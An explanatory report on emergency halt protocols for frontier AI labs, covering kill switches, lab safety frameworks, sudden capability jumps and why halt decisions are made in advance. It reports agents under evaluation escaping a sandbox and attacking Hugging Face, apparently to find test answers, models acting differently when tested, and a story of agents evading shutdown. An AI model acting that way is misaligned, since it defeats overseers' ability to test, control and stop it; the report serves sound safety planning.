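# Emergency halt protocols in frontier AI labs: what must be settled before a sudden jump in capability

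## What an emergency halt protocol is and what it has to settle

An emergency halt is an immediate stop to the training, testing or use of an AI model because of suspected serious danger. A halt protocol is a plan written in advance for triggering, carrying out and ending such a stop. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, would need one. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would need it most after a sudden jump (or discontinuity), a rise in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted, because a lab could then be running a model for which it had prepared no safeguards.

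People often call an emergency halt protocol a "big red button" or a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that an organisation believes are contributing to a harmful event. A protocol needs this shutdown mechanism, but it must also specify who uses it, when, and what they do afterwards.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how societies halt dangerous machines, starts from the red button beside an escalator. The hazard is in plain view, anyone can recognise it, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. A halt in an AI lab has none of these features. The hazard may exist only as a test result or a pattern in computer logs that only a few specialists can read. The engineer who notices it may have no right to stop a project the company has spent months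 on. Stopping also does damage, such as interrupting research and cutting customers off from a service they depend on.

Even an escalator's stop button fails if nobody presses it. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, outside Boston, and the steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. Braddish reported in *Escalator accident* that surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, according to Perez, and nobody pressed the marked button for more than twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

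Perez acknowledges that the case is unusual, citing research on filmed public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. We can't infer from one death how often people fail to press a stop button, but the case does show that it is possible for no one to act even when the hazard is visible, the button is marked and anyone is allowed to press it. In late July the same escalator trapped a second rider, after the transit authority had run a campaign reminding the public to use the buttons. The person ahead pressed the stop button, the television station WHDH (2026) reported. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

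Operators also worry about unnecessary stops. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. A lab writing a halt protocol has to weigh the same risks of failing to stop when it should and stopping when it doesn't need to, with much less evidence.

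### How a frontier model is made, and what there is to stop

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is one continuous process of producing or improving a model on a large set of chips. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code while a program corrects the weights. The system periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Halting a pretraining run is technically easy because engineers can end the job and lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. The model takes no actions in the outside world at this stage, so the purpose of a halt is to prevent an ability from growing further.

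Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to how the attempts score. During this stage, many copies of the model run code and use tools, normally inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them from reaching anything outside. To halt RL, someone has to stop these running copies as well as the weight updates.

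Before and during these stages, the lab runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous things. A test can cause an emergency, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab, for example to write code or do research, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a halt at this stage. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and they paused access. A protocol triggered only by bad test scores would have missed these failures. Staff restored limited access after building new evaluations and adding monitoring.

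When customers use a released model through an app or their own software, it runs on chips that the lab owns or rents, so the lab can still cut off their access. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If a lab instead publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies on their own machines, and a halt inside the lab does not stop those copies.

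Perez distinguishes between a model that uses tools and the program that carries out its requests. When someone asks a model to send an email, for example, the model only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the message. People can therefore stop the action by cancelling the program's passwords or cutting its connection, whatever text the model produces. The weights remain on disk after such a stop, and someone could still restart or steal them.

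### Four things that "pause" can mean

A lab can stop a training run. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it announced a two-week pause in RL training for a model it meant to deploy. A lab can also shut down running copies, as Anthropic did with its two models in June. It can delay a release while internal work continues. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. Companies or countries can also agree to stop or slow down together. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked for an international capacity to do that.

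An emergency halt protocol mainly covers training runs and running copies of a model, and the decision to halt them lies within one lab. Delaying a release does little about a danger that arises during training or internal use. Agreements between companies take negotiation, and a lab with a model misbehaving on its own machines may have only hours. The lab also cannot count on the authorities to stop the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined what would happen if the United States concluded that an AI system had escaped control and tried to cut its electricity. It found that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly, and that on-site backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. The paper covers only electricity, but its findings suggest that the lab's own staff are best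 placed to act first.

### What the labs have already promised

Most existing commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which labs describe the dangerous abilities their strongest models might have, how they test for them, what safeguards they use and who makes the decisions. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a lab says it will add safeguards or stop. Common examples are the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or do AI research as well as a human expert.

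Thresholds are used in if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, defined in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under his definition, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the model is close to having the ability.

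*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by March 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting deployment plans, and seven set conditions for halting development plans. The frameworks of xAI, Cohere and Nvidia set neither kind of condition. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR read allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or below. All twelve frameworks provide for revision, so these counts may have changed since.

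A lab that promises to stop still needs a plan for stopping. The promise itself can be loosely worded. The Google DeepMind framework that Karnofsky quoted in 2024 let the company either put work on hold or "implement additional protocols". In October 2026, Perez claimed that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model already running. This is compatible with METR's counts, which cover plans to deploy or develop models. However, labs build machinery that their frameworks do not describe, so engineers may be able to halt a running model even if no framework provides for it. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that cuts off model output to a research job once a person or a monitoring program has marked the job as stopped. It does this within 35 seconds, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026).

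### The four dimensions of a stop

Perez separates that kind of machinery from the rest of the problem by describing every stop along four dimensions. Technical affordances are what people can interrupt, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority is who may interrupt, under what conditions and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that is enough to justify stepping in. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a halt. The table summarizes his comparison of three cases.

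| Dimension | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in stages; an abrupt stop is itself hazardous | Parts of the system; the rest may keep running, and the system may work around the halt |
| Who may do it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Developer, customer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
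| On what evidence | A hazard in plain sight | Limits fixed beforehand in standards and licences | Largely the company's own judgement, on evidence that the system can corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts | Ordinary people's | Certified experts' and officials' | Nobody's alone; developer, customer and user each know a part |

The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that one dimension of a halt protocol can be settled while others are not. The company had the technical means to cut access whenever it chose, but everything else was in dispute. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. According to Perez, the central disagreement was over who should make the final decision about a model's safety.

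His column for AI agents describes systems already spread across many companies. A model still inside one lab is easier to handle. Authority over it looks closer to that in the chemical plant, because one firm holds the weights, writes the software around them and employs the people who monitor the model. The firm can set limits in advance, train operators and rehearse the steps of a halt. The evidence is the weak point, because the lab judges its own model and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test.

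### The questions a complete protocol answers

Perez's dimensions cover the start of a halt better than its middle and end, which none of the forty laws and policies he surveyed fully covers either. A complete protocol needs answers to eight questions.

1. What starts a halt? The trigger is the evidence or event that, under the protocol, sets one in motion. It might be a test score above a capability threshold, an alarm from monitoring software, or conduct that no one had thought to list.
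2. Who may order it? The power could lie with the chief executive, a safety officer or the whole staff. Stop-work authority is the right of any worker to stop an operation thought dangerous, without permission or punishment.
3. What does it cover? A halt might take in one run, all copies of one model, or related models too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for outside control over labs, lists three actions that a stop could block: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. As worded, none of these reaches a run already under way inside one.
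4. In what order do staff stop things, and how fast? Agents may leave scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind them, which someone has to close one by one. Staff also have to preserve the records that investigators will need. Feldgoise and colleagues would have responders look for the least disruptive measure that will work, find out who controls it, and check that it has worked.
5. Who hears about it, and when? Candidates include the board, the government, the owners of rented data centres, rival labs with similar models, and anyone the system may have harmed.
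6. How long does it last? A halt can lapse after a fixed period unless someone renews it, or stand until someone lifts it. The choice decides who has to make the argument.
7. What allows work to resume? One answer is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough to go ahead. Anthropic's June withdrawal ended in stages, after the company had trained a filter to block the demonstrated bypass.
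8. What makes the lab keep to the plan? A company can ignore a document that it wrote for itself. Contracts and laws are possible remedies, and so is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

The answers depend on one another. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single joint effort to build very advanced AI, would let any staff member who fears imminent and extreme risk trigger an initial halt. Longer halts would need increasingly senior approval, and training would resume only after technical teams had presented a safety case to the board. The project can let all staff trigger a halt because a junior employee can impose only a short one. If even that short halt required a full safety case before work could resume, a researcher with a half-formed worry would have good reason to keep it to herself.

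## How sudden jumps in capability can be, and how late a lab would notice

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

discontinuity = (observed value − value the trend predicted) ÷ yearly progress

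Suppose a technology's performance measured 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. The trend predicts 610 units today. If a new machine reaches 800, it exceeds the trend by 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. A technology that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend line all at once scores zero years, because it has only reached the level the trend predicted.

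AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied this measure to 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and one of a century or more in 15. The first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced message speed as much as 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. Many of the trends before these jumps were too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Counting only clear departures from a well-established trend, the researchers found ten events that produced a jump of more than a century, and such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. The group chose trends it suspected contained jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

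Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, error rates in image recognition and the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, contained a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. The image recognition trend included AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the current wave of AI. But a lab could be in serious trouble if a model arrived just six months ahead of its safeguards, and the study did not count jumps that small.

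### The measure applied to recent models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines dozens of tests of AI models into a single score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, scored 167 in September 2026, almost thirteen months later. The trend of 15 points a year would have put Astra at about 166, so it scored about one point above the trend, which is equal to three or four weeks of progress.

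Epoch AI also gives a slightly slower rate, 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put Astra about seven weeks ahead of the trend. Neither estimate of Astra's lead is reliable, because Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for the best recent models are about six points wide, or five months of progress. Astra may not have been ahead of the trend at all, and a second index also suggests this. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, scored Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above Astra's predecessor.

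The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came closer to a real jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later. According to Epoch AI, the best scores had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, o1-mini arrived about seven months early. Epoch has since concluded that the pace roughly doubled in April 2024, to about 15 points a year, which would make o1-mini only eleven weeks early. Anyone judging o1-mini at its release would have known only the earlier rate, so a lab should expect to overestimate some jumps at first and correct its estimates later.

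### On trend by one measure, a jump by another

Astra looks very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions and that people can reliably solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In early September, Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. AI Impacts' method can't express this jump as years of earlier progress, because it needs at least two earlier results to establish a trend. But a lab that had seen only the March score would have had little reason to plan for 62.7% by September.

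Steady improvement can produce a leap like this. Suppose a game takes fifty correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 90% of the time will finish 0.5% of its games. If its accuracy rises to 99%, it will finish about 60%. ARC-AGI-3 scores games in a more complicated way, but any task with many steps and little room for error behaves somewhat like this. An index that averages dozens of tests smooths out such leaps, because at any moment most of the tests have scores near the bottom or top of their range and only a few are in the middle, where scores rise steeply.

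A lab can also improve some of a model's skills more than others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding test where Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. AI Impacts found a more extreme case in nuclear weapons. They brought a jump in the energy released per weight of explosive equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the group found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective.

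A general capability index is a poor alarm for a halt protocol. Breaking into a defended network takes many steps in a row, so a model could become good at it within one release while its overall score stays on trend.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples, such as multi-digit arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If the paper is right, nobody can forecast such an ability by testing small models and extrapolating.

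*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these leaps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the examples appeared under two scoring methods that gave no partial credit, so a sum with four of its five digits right counted as a failure. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct one, the same family of models improved smoothly with size.

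Later work found that some jumps persist when the scoring changes, and that a lab can predict some of them, though not far ahead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that when small models were trained directly on a task, the rise appeared at a smaller scale. In the best cases, this made it possible to predict the rise for models trained with up to four times as much computing.

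All-or-nothing scoring is often right for judging danger, because an attack that breaks down at the last step has usually failed. But partial credit gives earlier warning. A lab that records how far a model gets through a simulated attack can see progress while the rate of complete success is still close to zero.

### AI systems that do AI research

Past trends will be a poor guide if AI systems take over the research that improves them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company already delegates a growing share of its development work to its own models, but that no system can yet design its successor unaided and such a system is not inevitable.

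*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a forecast by Samuel Hammond, who argues that the danger comes when labs automate the whole research process. Until now, he says, human delays between releases have given researchers time to probe each model and strengthen its safeguards. Once those delays are gone, he expects an advance as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. That advance was about 8 points on Epoch's scores, so one a day would be roughly 200 times the current pace. Hammond also extrapolates from how often labs release models to predict one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubts that a daily cadence makes sense. The extrapolation is weak support for his forecast, because release counts don't measure how much each model improves, and OpenAI's flagship releases that autumn were still more than two months apart.

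Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no additional researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the pace of discovery by two routes. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make models more capable, which lets the models help with the research. The model measures each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when:

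(effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making algorithms 1% better raises the pace of discovery by 0.5% directly and raises capability by 0.4%, and that each 1% gain in capability adds another 1% to the pace of discovery. The total is 0.5 + (0.4 × 1) = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows. If each 1% gain in capability added 1.5% instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. Fully automating research does not guarantee that growth speeds up, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may rise faster than the machines improve. Research can also run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

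On a rough calibration, the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and say it has been rising. Their estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much faster they work, which are weak evidence.

Anthropic's own assessments fit this picture. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model's research ability was on the expected trendline and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. A month later, it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, which is roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A company has reasons to prefer that conclusion, but Epoch's index also shows no sharp upturn through the summer.

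*Lossy self-improvement*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste. Two of the economists from the paper on self-improvement are less confident. In a note published by METR (2026), they list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid one. Even an acceleration that ended after a few months could carry a model past several capability thresholds before the lab had safeguards for the first.

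### How far ability can grow between tests

Early frontier safety frameworks set testing intervals by computing power and by the calendar. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Its 2024 revision kept the fourfold rule but let six months' worth of later improvements build up between tests. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

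Recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. Researchers measure this length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and usually count a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. Between two tests, the length grows by a factor of 2^(interval ÷ doubling time). The last column of the table shows how much it would grow if AI research doubled the pace.

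| Time between tests | Growth at a four-month doubling | Growth at a two-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

At the current pace, a model line that handles ten-hour tasks at one test would handle 17-hour tasks three months later and 28-hour tasks after six months. These figures are smooth averages, but real models arrive in steps, so most of a six-month gain might come with a single checkpoint. If ability crosses a threshold at a random moment between tests, the lab will learn of it half a testing interval late on average, plus the time needed to run the tests and agree on what they mean. The measurements are also unreliable at the top of the range, where METR obtained conflicting readings for GPT-5.6 Sol.

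A rule tied to the size of training runs can miss gains in capability entirely. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that it can run more frequently. Better tools around a model can also make it more capable without changing its weights.

Measuring the pace of research directly is also slow. Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets the danger line at AI that makes a lab's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. A lab that used to halve the computing needed to train a given model every twelve months would then halve it every four, an eightfold saving in a year. The proposed alarm has a lower threshold, double the old pace, and labs would measure progress every two months. But to rule out a lucky streak,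 a lab would have to see three years' worth of progress within 18 months, or one year's worth within six months if AI was very likely the cause. By then the acceleration would have been under way for half a year or more. The note acknowledges that this alarm fails if progress speeds up suddenly, and adds a second one, a test of whether AI can carry out many research tasks alone. If its models passed, a lab would pause unless strong protections were already in place.

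Once a lab runs the right test, it can reach a conclusion quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the result of several days of internal tests on Astra, then unreleased. The company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for cyberattacks. Less than two weeks later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. The several days cover only the time OpenAI took to test the model and interpret the results, and Astra may have had the ability for some time before anyone tested for it. A lab can also take longer to notice what a model has done than to measure what it could do. OpenAI recognised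 its own agents' part in the July attack on Hugging Face only a week after the attack had ended.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. This closes a gap left by testing on a fixed schedule. A lab that tests every three months could finish a model the day after a test, and its engineers could then use it for most of a quarter before the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), so a quarterly schedule could have missed a whole generation.

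Stage reviews can still come too late in two cases. During research, models run code and use tools inside sandboxes, so a model can gain and use a dangerous ability before the first review. Also, once a model is in internal use, staff may replace it with a later checkpoint or give it better tools. If the lab treats that as an update rather than a new deployment, employees will use the stronger system before anyone has tested it.

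## Why the decision is said to need making in advance

With more frequent tests, a lab finds out sooner that something is wrong, but someone still has to decide to stop. Advocates of halt protocols argue that the lab should make most of that decision before there is anything to stop. Their argument has five premises:

1. A sudden jump in capability leaves little time.
2. The evidence will be ambiguous.
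3. The people deciding will lose something by stopping.
4. Each short delay will look reasonable.
5. Nobody can build a shutdown procedure during the emergency.

If all five hold, a lab that hasn't made the decision in advance will probably stop too late or not at all, even if everyone in it means well. Most of these points appear in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a late-2023 essay in Second Thoughts by Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the start-up that became Google Docs. He wrote it just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then gave way under pressure. He asks whether people would press an AI's off button even if they had one that worked.

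### Little time, and evidence open to two readings

A halt prevents harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

Deciding in advance mainly shortens the time between noticing a problem and agreeing to stop. It would not have helped during the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after it was over. But when an alarm comes in time, a long argument about what to do can use up the time left to act. With a shutdown tool as fast as OpenAI's Control Room, nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem and agreeing to stop.

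The July attack also shows that people can disagree widely about the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the episode may have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed that the threshold was crossed. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents were extremely focused on solving a cybersecurity test and concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers. One engineer could read this as cheating on a test, and another as a readiness to attack third parties whenever it is useful. The logs are consistent with both readings, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to choose the milder one.

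Capability tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky warns in his Carnegie Endowment primer that a model may fail a test but succeed with a different prompt or better tools, or may pass only because it has memorised similar tasks. He doubts that anyone will ever completely rule out a dangerous ability. A lab therefore has to choose how much doubt it will accept, and it can do so before a decision about any particular model depends on that choice.

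General agreement that labs should stop leaves open when they should do so. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an early survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A lab could agree and still never pause, because the statement doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous enough.

### What a halt costs the person who orders it

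A simple rule for the decision is to halt when:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that carrying on leads to disaster, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of halting. The American judge Learned Hand used much the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. The rule assumes that halting removes all the danger. If it removes only half the danger, the expected loss, p × L, must exceed twice C for a halt to be worthwhile.

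Suppose a halt causes a loss of 1 unit and a disaster causes a loss of 1,000. The lab should then halt once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. But suppose the person deciding feels the full loss from a halt and counts only 1% of the loss from a disaster, because most of it would fall on strangers. That person counts the disaster as a loss of 10 units, which raises the threshold to 10%. If the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 10%, the person in charge would not want a halt even though society would. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the hundredfold gap between the thresholds depends only on the share of the disaster's loss that the decider counts.

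Newman gives reasons to expect such a gap. Shutting down an AI system harms easily identified people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while the benefit is spread over everyone on Earth, each of whom avoids some disaster of unknown kind and likelihood. The person in charge has also worked every day on the assumption that the system stays on, so any reason to switch it off will be new and easy to discount.

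A correct halt also tends to look like a mistake afterwards. If a lab halts whenever the risk reaches 0.1%, 999 out of 1,000 halts will interrupt something that would have ended harmlessly. In the remaining case, the halt will prevent the disaster, so nobody will see it. Newman makes this point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched on January 28, 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold. All seven crew members died. Had NASA waited for warmer weather, there would have been no explosion to show that the engineers were right.

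He treats *Challenger* as a case of leaders who were reluctant to call a halt. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that communication had failed too. The officials who made the final decision did not know that the contractor had at first recommended against launching. Engineers testified that managers had wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe. A lab that wants to avoid this has to find leaders willing to stop, and also settle who hears a warning and whether people must prove that continuing is safe or that it is unsafe.

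His other example of reluctance is Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Mayor Ray Nagin did not order a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until the day before the storm arrived, and according to Newman more than 70,000 people could not leave. The *Times-Picayune* reported that weekend that city lawyers were still checking whether Nagin could give the order, because the city might be liable for closing hotels and businesses. The lawyers could have answered that question months earlier.

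### Delays that each look reasonable

In November 2022, NASA left its Artemis I moon rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. Newman says the decision-makers kept persuading themselves that the forecast did not show excessive winds. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket. He does not mention that the rocket came through with minor damage and launched six days after the hurricane reached Florida. That success makes it harder for the next person who argues for caution.

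Newman picked his cases because people stopped too late or not at all, so they cannot show how often delay is a mistake. Waiting is sometimes right. For example, using the invented figures above, if every day of carrying on adds 0.02% to the chance of disaster, waiting one day adds 0.2 units of expected loss. If tomorrow's test has a 30% chance of showing that no halt is needed, waiting for it also reduces expected loss by 0.3 units, so the team should wait.

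The next day the team does the same calculation and gets the same answer. After five days it has run a total risk of 0.1%, which would have justified a halt at the start, and after ten days the total has doubled. The team's mistake is to keep putting the chance of a clear answer at 30%. After four tests without a clear answer, it should expect less from the fifth, and once the chance falls below 20%, it should halt. But a team that wants to keep going has an incentive not to lower its estimate. A protocol can deal with this by allowing one further test, with a deadline, and requiring a halt if the result is still unclear.

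Waiting may also be more dangerous with an AI system than with a storm, because an AI system can react to being investigated, while observing a hurricane does not change its course. In a short story at the end of Newman's essay, a board gives its engineers 24 hours to investigate some suspicious AI agents. The agents notice that some of their servers have gone offline and use the time to move beyond the company's reach.

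### Why nobody can write the procedure during the emergency

To show how much work a shutdown could take, Newman imagines an engineer at OpenAI in 2023 who discovers that GPT-4 is about to copy itself across the internet. She would have to switch off ChatGPT and several services for outside programmers, all of which ran in data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own copies, so she would need its help too. Both firms probably also had experimental copies, perhaps with no complete list.

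A successful shutdown can be reversed by accident. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay about 16 hours after release because Twitter users had learned to make it produce offensive messages. A week later, staff testing it accidentally put it back online.

This premise requires the least speculation about how people will behave. Someone has to list the copies, find out who controls each one and arrange contacts at other companies, and none of this goes faster during a crisis. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports, as a common finding of the institute's research on advanced AI, that people must develop crisis tools and plans long before the crisis, but the page offers no evidence for this.

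Many people inside the labs agree. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, signed the July letter in which lab employees asked for the means to slow down together. He thinks deliberate slowing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but if someone attempts it, he would rather they research and plan it first than impose it suddenly in reaction to a crisis. His comment is one of seventy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied from the letter's website into *Pacing the Frontier*. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, says a mechanism invented in a crisis is sure to be bad, and he worries that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands.

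thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but would consider it negligent not to have a plan for one. Ball, Sawyer and Drago are all discussing a slowdown across many companies. A halt inside one lab is easier to arrange, but an emergency also leaves far less time to do so.

### Rules that people fix while they are calm

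Stock exchanges have dealt with a similar problem for decades. On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. A presidential commission then recommended automatic trading halts, and the exchanges introduced them the following year. Under the current rule, trading stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another fifteen if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the markets for the day. The shorter stops do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 7% falls stopped trading on four days.

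On those four days, no official had to judge whether the panic was bad enough, or take the blame for stopping. Traders knew in advance what the rule was and how long each stop would last. A lab can copy the deadlines and the automatic start, but it has no single public number that everyone accepts, like a share index.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the option of backing down. This is a form of precommitment, which means limiting now what one can do later. Schelling's later essays apply the idea to self-control. He describes a clinic in Denver where a doctor addicted to cocaine could write a letter to the state medical board confessing his drug use. The clinic kept the letter and would mail it if a random test found cocaine. The threat worked because the doctor could not take the letter back, whereas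 a lab that can rewrite its own halt policy overnight has given up much less.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says that it will not pay for dams there. People expect the government to protect any houses that are built, so they build. The government then pays for the dams, because that is the better choice once there are houses on the plain. Everyone would have been better off if the government had been unable to change its mind, even though it was neither foolish nor corrupt.

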